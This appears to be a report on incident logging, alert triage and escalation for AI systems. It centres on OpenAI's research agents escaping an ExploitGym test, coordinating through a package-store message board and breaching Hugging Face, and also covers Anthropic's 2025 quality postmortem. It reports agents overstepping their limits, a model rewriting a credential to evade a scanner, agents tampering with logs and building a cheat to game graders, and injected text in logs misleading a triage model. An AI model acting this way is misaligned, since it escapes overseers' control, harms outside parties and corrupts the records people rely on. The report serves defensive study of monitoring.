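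By September, both developers had moved towards letting customers store the text themselves. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. In both systems, software looks for patterns across a customer's recent traffic, which can stay in storage the customer controls. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on the two general-access models named in the announcement.

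The two systems differ in who receives their findings. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's flags go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must therefore provide staff to review the alerts.

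That works well if the danger is a stolen password or a runaway agent, because the customer wants to stop both and knows what its normal traffic looks like, but it works badly if the people misusing the model are the ones who receive the alert. OpenAI's arrangement handles this case better, though a category and a severity are little evidence if the customer insists the work was legitimate. A campaign spread across several customers would probably be harder to investigate under either system, because no single person could read all the text.

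### Keeping metadata without the text

A company can also keep the account, time, model version, tool names and data volumes for a year while deleting the text of prompts and answers after a month. This metadata would often show when an incident began and which accounts it touched, but seldom what anyone intended. A "zero retention" contract may already permit a company to keep some of it, and Willing advises buyers to ask whether the promise covers logs, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts and answers.

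Metadata sometimes contains content. When OpenAI's agents began writing their messages into folder names in July, a log of new folder names alone would have captured the conversation. Similarly, if a customer names a file after a patient, a log of file names would contain the patient's name, which creates a problem for privacy staff.

### Who may open the text

Even when a record exists, the engineer on call may not be allowed to read it. Microsoft warns that minimal logging and restricted retention leave less evidence after an incident, and advises companies to decide in advance how to balance privacy with the needs of an investigation. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to debug poor answers.

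By default, no Anthropic employee can read conversations kept under the June policy. A few approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't suppress or alter. Security teams use similar arrangements, often called break-glass access, for emergencies. A workable version has designated people who can approve access at any hour, limits access to certain accounts and dates, ends it automatically, and has someone else check afterwards what the responder opened.

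OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer with advance written notice, under one of two arrangements. Under the first, it keeps the text in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. Software can search these logs, but a human investigator has little more than the software's findings to work with. Under the second, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read text that classifiers have flagged.

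If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the developer cannot grant emergency access. Under Private Safety Processing, for example, OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys, so a responder who needs to read a session must ask the customer to share it. On a weekend, the customer may not share it until after the incident is over.

Access rules have to cover who may change records as well as who may read them, because a log that an agent can write to is poor evidence against that agent. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. The attempts it observed to alter records of tool use did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors read.

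### The EU's six-month minimum

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The provider develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate.

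The legal category "high-risk" includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. It usually excludes general-purpose chatbots. The Act doesn't require a full transcript. Its most detailed logging requirements apply to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

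An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act's duties to report serious incidents are separate.

Keeping records for six months would have covered OpenAI's 90-day gap. But the Act would not have helped even if its duties had applied, because it exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

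### Suspending deletion

Once a company declares an incident, it can issue a preservation order, also called a legal hold, telling staff to stop deleting the relevant records. Courts can also order a company to keep records, and both developers' terms allow longer retention where the law requires it.

An order to preserve records protects only those that still exist. When a customer with zero retention turns storage on for one of its workspaces, Anthropic keeps only requests sent after the change, so a customer that waits until it discovers an attack gets no record of how the attack started. For the same reason, responders should suspend deletion while they are still judging whether an alert is real. If the alert is false, they can lift the hold and let the records expire, having used some extra storage and kept someone's data a few days longer.

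The scope of a hold needs more care. Holding every conversation would keep text that millions of uninvolved people had asked the company to delete, but holding only one account's records may miss other accounts the same attacker used. Responders can start with the accounts, agent versions and dates they already suspect, add the linked records from the identity and network logs, and widen the hold as they find more.

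Containment can also destroy evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI had to remove files, including the Hugging Face credentials, that its agents had left publicly visible on an outside account. It arranged to preserve the files before removing them.

Customers who keep their own logs have to carry out the hold themselves, because the developer can't suspend deletion in storage it doesn't control. For example, OpenAI lets its enterprise customers export logs from their ChatGPT workspaces to their own legal-search and security tools, and those copies follow the customer's deletion schedule. The developer therefore needs a contract that obliges the customer to suspend deletion, and a named contact there who can be reached by phone.

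## How ordinary signals become alerts

A company can suspend deletion only after someone has noticed a problem. On a busy service, software has to pick out the few records that a person should review. It can apply fixed rules, look for departures from a baseline, act on a safety classifier's scores, or have a language model read and rank the records. Companies often combine these methods because they fail in different ways.

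| Method | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Fields in one or more log entries | An alert whenever a set condition holds | Misses whatever its author did not foresee |
| Baseline | Past and present values of a measurement for one account, machine or agent | A measure of how unusual the present value is, with an alert beyond a set limit | Flags harmless changes and gets used to harmful ones that build up slowly |
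| Classifier score | The text of a message or session | A score per category, with an alert above a threshold | Flags harmless text that resembles harmful text, and misses harm outside its categories |
| Language model | Alerts with the logs around them, or a whole transcript | A ranking with written reasons | Produces a convincing but wrong explanation |

The insurance company in the earlier example could have caught its mistake with one rule that raised an alert when the owner of an emailed file was not the customer receiving it. But the company would have had to anticipate this mistake and join the audit log to the tool-call trace as entries arrived. The other methods would probably have missed it. The amount of data was normal, and the classifier score was near zero. A language model reading the trace would have found what looked like good service, a search for "Lund claim report" followed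 by an email containing one of the results.

### How each method works and fails

Fixed rules run quickly and take little compute, and a responder can read the condition to see exactly why an alert fired. They work poorly against an agent that keeps trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used only internally, that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then rewrote the credential in a form the scanner did not detect.

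Alarms based on an internet address's reputation have a similar weakness. The agents that broke into Hugging Face passed their commands through well-known public websites, and the IT company noze points out in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that such alarms don't fire for these sites.

Some alert rules rarely raise false alarms. If a security team leaves a decoy password on a server and no legitimate program uses it, any attempt to log in with it deserves attention. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists similar tripwires among the company's planned improvements.

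Software can detect unusual activity by comparing it with a baseline, without a list of known attacks. For example, it might calculate that an account averages 200 requests an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 40, and raise an alert above 320, three standard deviations over the average. If usage follows a bell curve, a legitimate account exceeds that limit in about 0.135 per cent of hours, so a company watching 100,000 such accounts would get about 135 false alerts an hour. Raising the limit to five standard deviations, or 400 requests, would remove nearly all of them, but a thief with a stolen password could then double the account's usual traffic without triggering an alert.

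Baselines also depend on the period they come from. A baseline built from June traffic on OpenAI's package store would have included the agents' messages as normal use.

The team chooses the score at which a classifier raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a student asking how a computer virus spreads. Even an accurate score may not distinguish the problem from authorised work. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were assigned to hack, so OpenAI's production safeguards would also have flagged the authorised hacking, without singling out the agents that left the test environment.

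A language model can use more context. For example, it can compare an agent's instructions with its tool calls and produce a one-sentence explanation of any mismatch. This takes much more compute than checking a rule. If an average session contains 5,000 tokens, reading ten million sessions a day means processing 50 billion tokens, while reading only the 10,000 sessions flagged by a detector that needs less compute means processing 50 million. Companies therefore have good reason to run the less compute-intensive methods first.

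The input to a language model that triages alerts can include text written by an attacker. A log entry could contain an instruction to ignore the activity or a claim that it is an approved test. One sensible precaution is to let the model move alerts up the queue but not close them.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. Its detector catches 99 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is for a harmful session.

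This is the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful, here one in a million. When harm is that rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alerts than true ones.

Now suppose a follow-up check examines every alert, keeping 95 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Share that is harmful |
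|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the detector | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After the follow-up check | 9.4 | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |

If a person needs half an hour per alert, the detector's 10,000 daily alerts would take 5,000 hours to review, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts, without the follow-up check. With it, about seven people could do the work. Faster triage alone would not be enough. Elastic Security Labs, part of a company that sells security software, says its in-house system of AI agents cut triage from 30 minutes to under three. At three minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would still occupy more than 60 people.

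Improving the detector's catch rate would barely change this, because a detector that caught every harmful session would find only one more every ten days. Reducing the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would spare the staff 9,000 alerts a day. But the importance of the extra catch depends on how severe the harm is. The two stages together miss about four harmful sessions a week, which a company might accept for spam but not for help with a biological weapon.

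Teams also have trouble measuring what their detectors miss. They can review alerts to find the share that are real, but to measure misses they would have to search the sessions that nobody flagged. In this example, about one in 100 million of those sessions is harmful, which is too rare to find practically by random sampling. Teams have to rely on planted test cases and replays of known incidents, so the 99 per cent figure measures how well the detector catches harm that someone has already thought of.

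### Why two checks often make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the follow-up check is independent of the detector, so whatever led the detector to flag a harmless session doesn't affect the check's chance of clearing it. Real checks are rarely independent, because they often read the same text as the detector and were trained on similar examples.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from security students doing legal hacking exercises, and the follow-up check keeps half of these because they also look dangerous at that stage. It still keeps 1 per cent of the other 8,000. That leaves 1,080 false alerts instead of 100, and only about one alert in 116 is real. The team of seven reviewers would need more than 60 more people.

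Shared blind spots matter most when either of two detectors can raise an alert by itself. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both, but if the same disguise works on both, nearly 10 per cent do. A company that multiplies the two error rates without testing the detectors together may therefore underestimate the share of attacks it misses by a factor of nearly ten.

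Checks are more independent when they use different evidence. For example, one system might classify the conversation while another checks which machines the agent contacted. OpenAI's credential scanner examined the form of the text, and the model got around it by changing that form. But the model also wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. A monitor that read those comments and reasoning would have had a good chance of catching the evasion.

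Even then, one fault can disable both checks if they depend on the same logging service or administrator account. For example, the sensor credentials that OpenAI's agents obtained in July might let whoever holds them interfere with several detectors at once.

### How Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test while Hugging Face was running its normal public service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company already had a system for general security use, in which software looked for anomalies in security telemetry and a language model separated real signals from the daily noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion.

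Several warning signs together can justify waking someone up, even when investigating any one of them alone would waste time. Suppose one machine in 10,000 is compromised on a given day, and each of three signs is 20 times more likely on a compromised machine than on a healthy one. A single sign raises the chance of compromise to only about 1 in 500. If the signs are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 8,000 and raise the chance to about 44 per cent. But if all three have one harmless cause, such as a software update, this calculation badly overstates the danger.

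Hugging Face's early signals were weak. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to correlate "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent kept trying new routes. An agent that makes hundreds of failed attempts leaves plenty of evidence, but most of it is about routes that didn't work.

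The system detected the attack, but late. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, several security layers produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time and the alerts did not get the high priority they needed. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between Thursday 9 July and Monday 13 July. About two-thirds happened over the weekend, and the last came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access.

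Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem, though the company does not say so directly. It also does not disclose when the first signal appeared or how many false alerts the system normally produces. The case therefore shows that a language model can help find a real intrusion in ordinary security data, but not how much staff time the system takes up on days without an intrusion.

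### Anthropic's degraded answers in August 2025

In August 2025, customers using Anthropic's public products began to complain that its model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model. The model itself had not changed, and there was no attacker.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Correction |
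|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

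The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. At first, this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, measured performance, made spot checks and tried each change on a small group. These tests missed the problems that users were describing. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it may still reach the right answer and pass. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose results vary even when nothing is wrong. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, because a test on a correctly configured server can't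 reveal that customers' requests are going to a different one.

Users reported the problem earlier, but Anthropic couldn't easily interpret their reports. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints then jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine.

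Suppose users normally mark 5 per cent of answers as bad, but mark 10 per cent as bad when requests are misdirected. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misdirected, the overall rate rises from 5 per cent to 5.04 per cent, which would not trigger any sensible baseline alert. Even at the peak, when 16 per cent of requests were misdirected, the overall rate would reach only 5.8 per cent.

The fault affected many more people than the 0.8 per cent figure suggests. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The more messages someone sent, the more likely it was that at least one would be misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a string of bad answers while others had no trouble, and their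 reports contradicted each other.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by restricting engineers' access to the conversations they needed, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules were only one cause of the delay, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time they added. Even full access might not have helped much with the compiler bug, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

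Some of the missing evidence contained no private text. With the invented rates above, comparing bad ratings by server type would have shown 10 per cent on the wrong servers and 5 per cent elsewhere, a difference far easier to notice than 0.04 percentage points. Anthropic concedes that it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. A record of the server that handled each rated answer, and its software version, would have provided much of that connection.

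User reports remained useful after the investigation began. More than a week after Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5, they led the company to suspect that the compiler bug also affected Opus 3. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 on the evening of 12 September. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before deployment. This is a fixed rule that would have been easy to write beforehand if anyone had anticipated Thai greetings in English answers. The company also plans to build tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

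### OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents

OpenAI has more freedom to monitor its own staff's coding agents than Anthropic's engineers had when they were trying to diagnose faults in other people's conversations. OpenAI has long monitored those agents' chains of thought. A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, and the company argues in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

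OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that this monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads, which included the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

In 2026 OpenAI also changed what its monitors examine. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, staff found failures that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted them on a public website because the rules of the programming contest it was working on called for entrants to publish there. OpenAI paused access to the model.

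Many of OpenAI's earlier checks considered one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. The credential case showed how a model could take steps that each looked acceptable and still reach a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

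To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low severity, but it gives no percentages. The comparison is also approximate, because a replayed model may behave differently the second time.

The severity ratings are debatable. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, without good reason, it connected to the same user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. Both cases are minor if severity means the damage done, but a security team that rated attempts by the damage they could have done would probably rate both higher.

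OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. Its account doesn't include the number of sessions, alerts or false alarms, so outsiders can't repeat the base-rate calculation for these safeguards. Having the user review alerts first helps because the user knows what the model is supposed to be doing. But the user also wants the work finished, and may dismiss the next alert without checking it after several false alarms.

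OpenAI's expanded monitoring sends alerts to security and research staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These are targets, not measured response times, and together they allow up to an hour before a pause. That is a long time for agents as fast as those in the Hugging Face intrusion, which averaged about 320 actions an hour on the busiest day, 11 July.

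OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were openly exchanging messages about their tasks. But the company made this assessment knowing what had happened, and it doesn't say how many other alerts the team would have had to handle. Someone would also have had to stop the test in response to the page, and nobody did so in response to the port-sweep alert of 27 June.

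## How an alert is judged and passed to someone who can act

After triage, the engineer on call either acts on an alert or passes it to someone who can. The best public record of these decisions comes from the weeks before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation with production safeguards switched off, so the record shows how a company handled alerts from its own tests rather than a public product.

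A response can fail because no alert arrives, because people see the evidence but misjudge it, or because the people who could act never hear about it. More sensors help with the first problem, but they don't help a team that has already seen the evidence and decided to carry on.

### Severity levels, escalation and decision rights

A severity level is a grade that sets in advance how quickly staff must respond and whom they must tell. Each company writes its own scale, and the one below is an invented example.

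| Level | Example | Who must hear of it | Who may pause the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (lowest) | An agent tries a blocked website once and moves on | The team running the agent, next working day | That team |
| 3 | An agent keeps looking for a way around the block | The on-call security engineer, within hours | The on-call engineer |
| 2 | Agents reach machines outside their task, or coordinate in a way nobody approved | Heads of security and safety, within 30 minutes | The on-call engineer, without asking first |
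| 1 (highest) | Agents control company servers or enter another company's systems | Executives and lawyers, at any hour | The on-call engineer for the agents involved, executives for anything wider |

Level 2 is the hardest to grade because there is often no damage yet. A severity scale is more useful if it counts what the agent could do next and whether it is still running, as well as any damage so far. A scale that counts only damage would put an agent that reached the internet a minute ago near the bottom if it hadn't done any harm yet.

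Escalation means passing an alert to people with the authority or expertise to act on it. Expertise matters more when the alert involves agents. A security engineer knows what a port sweep is but may not know whether agents in separate tests should be exchanging messages. An alignment researcher would know that immediately but might overlook the port sweep. The alert also has to include the facts behind it, so that the next person can disagree with the first person's judgment. They can do that if the alert says "agents in separate tests are leaving each other messages", but not if it only says "Activity from a hacking test, no need to stop".

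Decision rights specify who may pause a system, isolate it, tell outsiders or start it again. There is a good case for making it easier to stop a system than to restart it, so that one engineer can stop a test alone but needs someone senior to restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes some time and the company can undo it, but a mistaken restart may let a break-in continue.

### Late May: a team sees the message board

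By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment had been leaving each other notes in readable text in the company's package store for two weeks, and some had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow.

OpenAI doesn't name the team or explain what record the team was looking at, how it interpreted that record, or whom it told. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the team decided not to interfere, halt the work or report it upwards. That goes a little beyond what OpenAI has disclosed. The company admits only that the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware that the board existed or that the messages were significant. That could also be true if the team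 had filed a report that nobody senior read. Either way, someone had detected the problem, so the failure was in interpreting or escalating it.

Other evidence from the same day pointed towards Hugging Face. In a workload that OpenAI considers unrelated to the later attack, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site, then set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI's logs recorded these requests, but the company doesn't say whether anyone looked at them before July.

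The delay mattered because OpenAI then began training a new "highly persistent" model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training to 11 June, 16 days after agents first got onto the internet through the store. This research model could read the messages that earlier agents had left, and it later did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Clearing the board and closing the store's route to the internet before 11 June would have taken little work compared with what followed.

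### 27 June: the port sweep

A security tool flagged a port sweep on Saturday 27 June. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The responders investigated well, and they had most of the important facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

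The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but one likely explanation is that the agents had been assigned to hack, so a port sweep looked like part of the test. However, each agent was supposed to work alone against its own target, so messages between agents and connections to the wider network fell outside the assignment, even if they might look ordinary in a hacking exercise. The responders needed to ask whether the agents had left their assigned area, and their own findings showed that they had.

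The responders seem to have missed that agents had created two administrator accounts on the package store the previous evening, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. Knowing this would have made the danger plainer. OpenAI reports that responders found evidence of an administrator-level compromise on 5 July and mentions no such finding on 27 June. Checking the store's list of users might have revealed both accounts.

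Stopping the run would still have helped. It would not have removed the administrator accounts, but it would have halted the agents in that run and given staff time to find the accounts. The first confirmed case of agents running their own commands on the store through an installed plugin came at 04:55 UTC on 29 June, more than a day after the alert.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear who decided that the evaluation could go on. Axios reported that on-call staff "determined" that it could, but the technical report says "advised". Advice implies that someone else decides, and OpenAI does not identify that person. If nobody else did, the advice became the decision by default. Clear decision rights would have required a named person to accept or reject the advice.

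### 5 to 7 July: the outage and the restart

The package store's outage began late on Saturday 4 July, and an alert followed on Sunday. By 19:50 UTC responders had opened a security incident. The signs of administrator-level compromise included an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, plugins that could run commands, and altered settings. Nobody doubted that the incident was serious. Responders took the store offline that day, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

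OpenAI repaired the compromised server quickly and fairly thoroughly. It closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, removed the shared credential from new workloads, limited the requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's developer. However, the leaders responsible for the response did not understand that agents had been using the store to work together. Staff had established this eight days earlier, but either the finding or its importance had not reached those leaders. Rebuilding the store wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

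Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board. The repair had closed particular routes but had not changed the tasks that led agents to look for them. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198.

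There was also a small warning before the restart. OpenAI's records show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store at 12:56 UTC on 6 July. An engineer who saw them could have been reassured that the new restrictions had apparently worked, or could equally have asked what was still making the attempts. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw them at the time.

Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew that agents were exploiting the store. OpenAI's own list of changes for 5 and 6 July supports his claim that it added no monitoring, because the list includes repairs and restrictions but no new alert. The list may be incomplete, and "negligence" is his judgement. But a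 team has an obvious reason to watch a service more closely when agents have just taken it over, even if the team knows nothing about a message board.

The restart also needed its own decision, separate from the repair. The repair team had to confirm that the hole was closed. Whoever approved the restart needed to know why agents had looked for a hole and whether they would look for another. The staff involved in May and on 27 June had much of that information.

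### 8 to 17 July: no alert at OpenAI

Once evaluations resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part in it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control across several groups of its servers.

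OpenAI's timeline contains no alert to its staff during this period, so this was a failure of detection. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover these evaluations, but some ordinary controls did react. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got around them through the package store. A blocked connection shows that a control worked, but it also records an agent's attempt to leave. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that nobody thought a blocked attempt worth noticing because OpenAI expected them.

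That explanation is plausible but unproven. With tens of thousands of agents, there may also have been too many refusals to review one by one. IANS recommends comparing activity across agents' sessions, because repeated probing and shared credentials may look suspicious only when someone views them together. Such a system might respond to a hundred agents trying the same route, though it would not respond to a single refusal.

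Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach.

In hindsight, OpenAI could have asked whether the attackers were its own agents, since it had recently cleaned up after agents that took over one of its servers. But many organisations run agents, and the leaders who might have asked did not yet understand how far OpenAI's agents had got. A rule could make finding such a connection depend less on a lucky guess. For example, whenever another company reports an attack by unidentified agents, a developer could check whether its own test systems had contacted that company.

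### 19 July: five hours and 34 minutes

The alert that ended the incident was about unusual calls to OpenAI's identity system. While staff assessed the alert, agents were extending their access to OpenAI's own systems.

| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 h 00 min | A security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | The timeline records the theft of credentials and the reading of 956 stored secrets |
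| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of a machine beneath the package store |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates a new administrator account on the store |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent completes a hacking task from the evaluation |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

At first, nothing in the record linked the alert to Hugging Face, so staff can't be faulted for missing the connection. The delay in stopping the runs is harder to assess. OpenAI writes that it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert". This is compatible with the table if most of the five and a half hours passed before or during the investigation. But the company doesn't disclose when someone first opened the alert, when they traced it to ExploitGym or who authorised the stop. Slow paging, slow triage or waiting for permission could each explain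 the delay, and each would need a different fix.

The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at weekends. OpenAI doesn't blame staffing, and its on-call engineers may work in other time zones. Still, three weekend alerts in just over three weeks are a good reason to check that someone with the authority to stop a test is available outside office hours. Hugging Face also had to learn the need for out-of-hours cover.

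Stopping the runs was the start of containment and left a great deal of work for the following days.

### What outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. For triage, the most relevant finding is how fast the agents acted. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked for every ExploitGym task. A judgement that activity is harmless can be out of date the same day, so a responder who lets a test continue should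 set a time to review it again.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Some kept going for days after they had the answers, which a responder who assumed they were only after the answers might not have expected.

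These findings cannot settle the argument over OpenAI's triage. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and investigation process were. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. The public account of who knew what in May, June and July therefore still comes only from OpenAI.

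Their terms also let OpenAI redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this access for incidents above a set severity. An investigator with those powers could get the evidence missing here by interviewing the on-call staff and reading the alert tickets.

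### Whether "could" or "should" is the right word

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying blog post. In the report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote "should have". The LessWrong essay reasonably emphasized this difference, since "should" concedes a mistake rather than just a missed possibility.

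"Should" is the better word for late May and 27 June, because staff knew that agents supposed to be isolated were communicating. They could see that the isolation had failed without knowing about the later attack. On 5 July, the leaders lacked that information, and the fault was in how the company passed it on. Hindsight most affects judgements about 17 July, when the only new evidence was another company's announcement.

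OpenAI could make a better defence than it has, but it hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff handled in those weeks. If hacking tests set off port-sweep alerts every day, letting one more run continue is easier to understand, though these responders had also found the message board. Critics rarely consider this possibility, and they can't assess it without OpenAI's figures.

The critics also disagree about what failed. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it didn't warn the researchers running the test. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* treats the failure to pass on what staff had seen as by far the worst mistake. Forlini is criticizing what happened during the days of the attack, while the essay is concerned with the weeks before it. The earlier mistake looks worse because OpenAI already had the evidence and could have acted on it without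 building anything new.

### OpenAI's new rules

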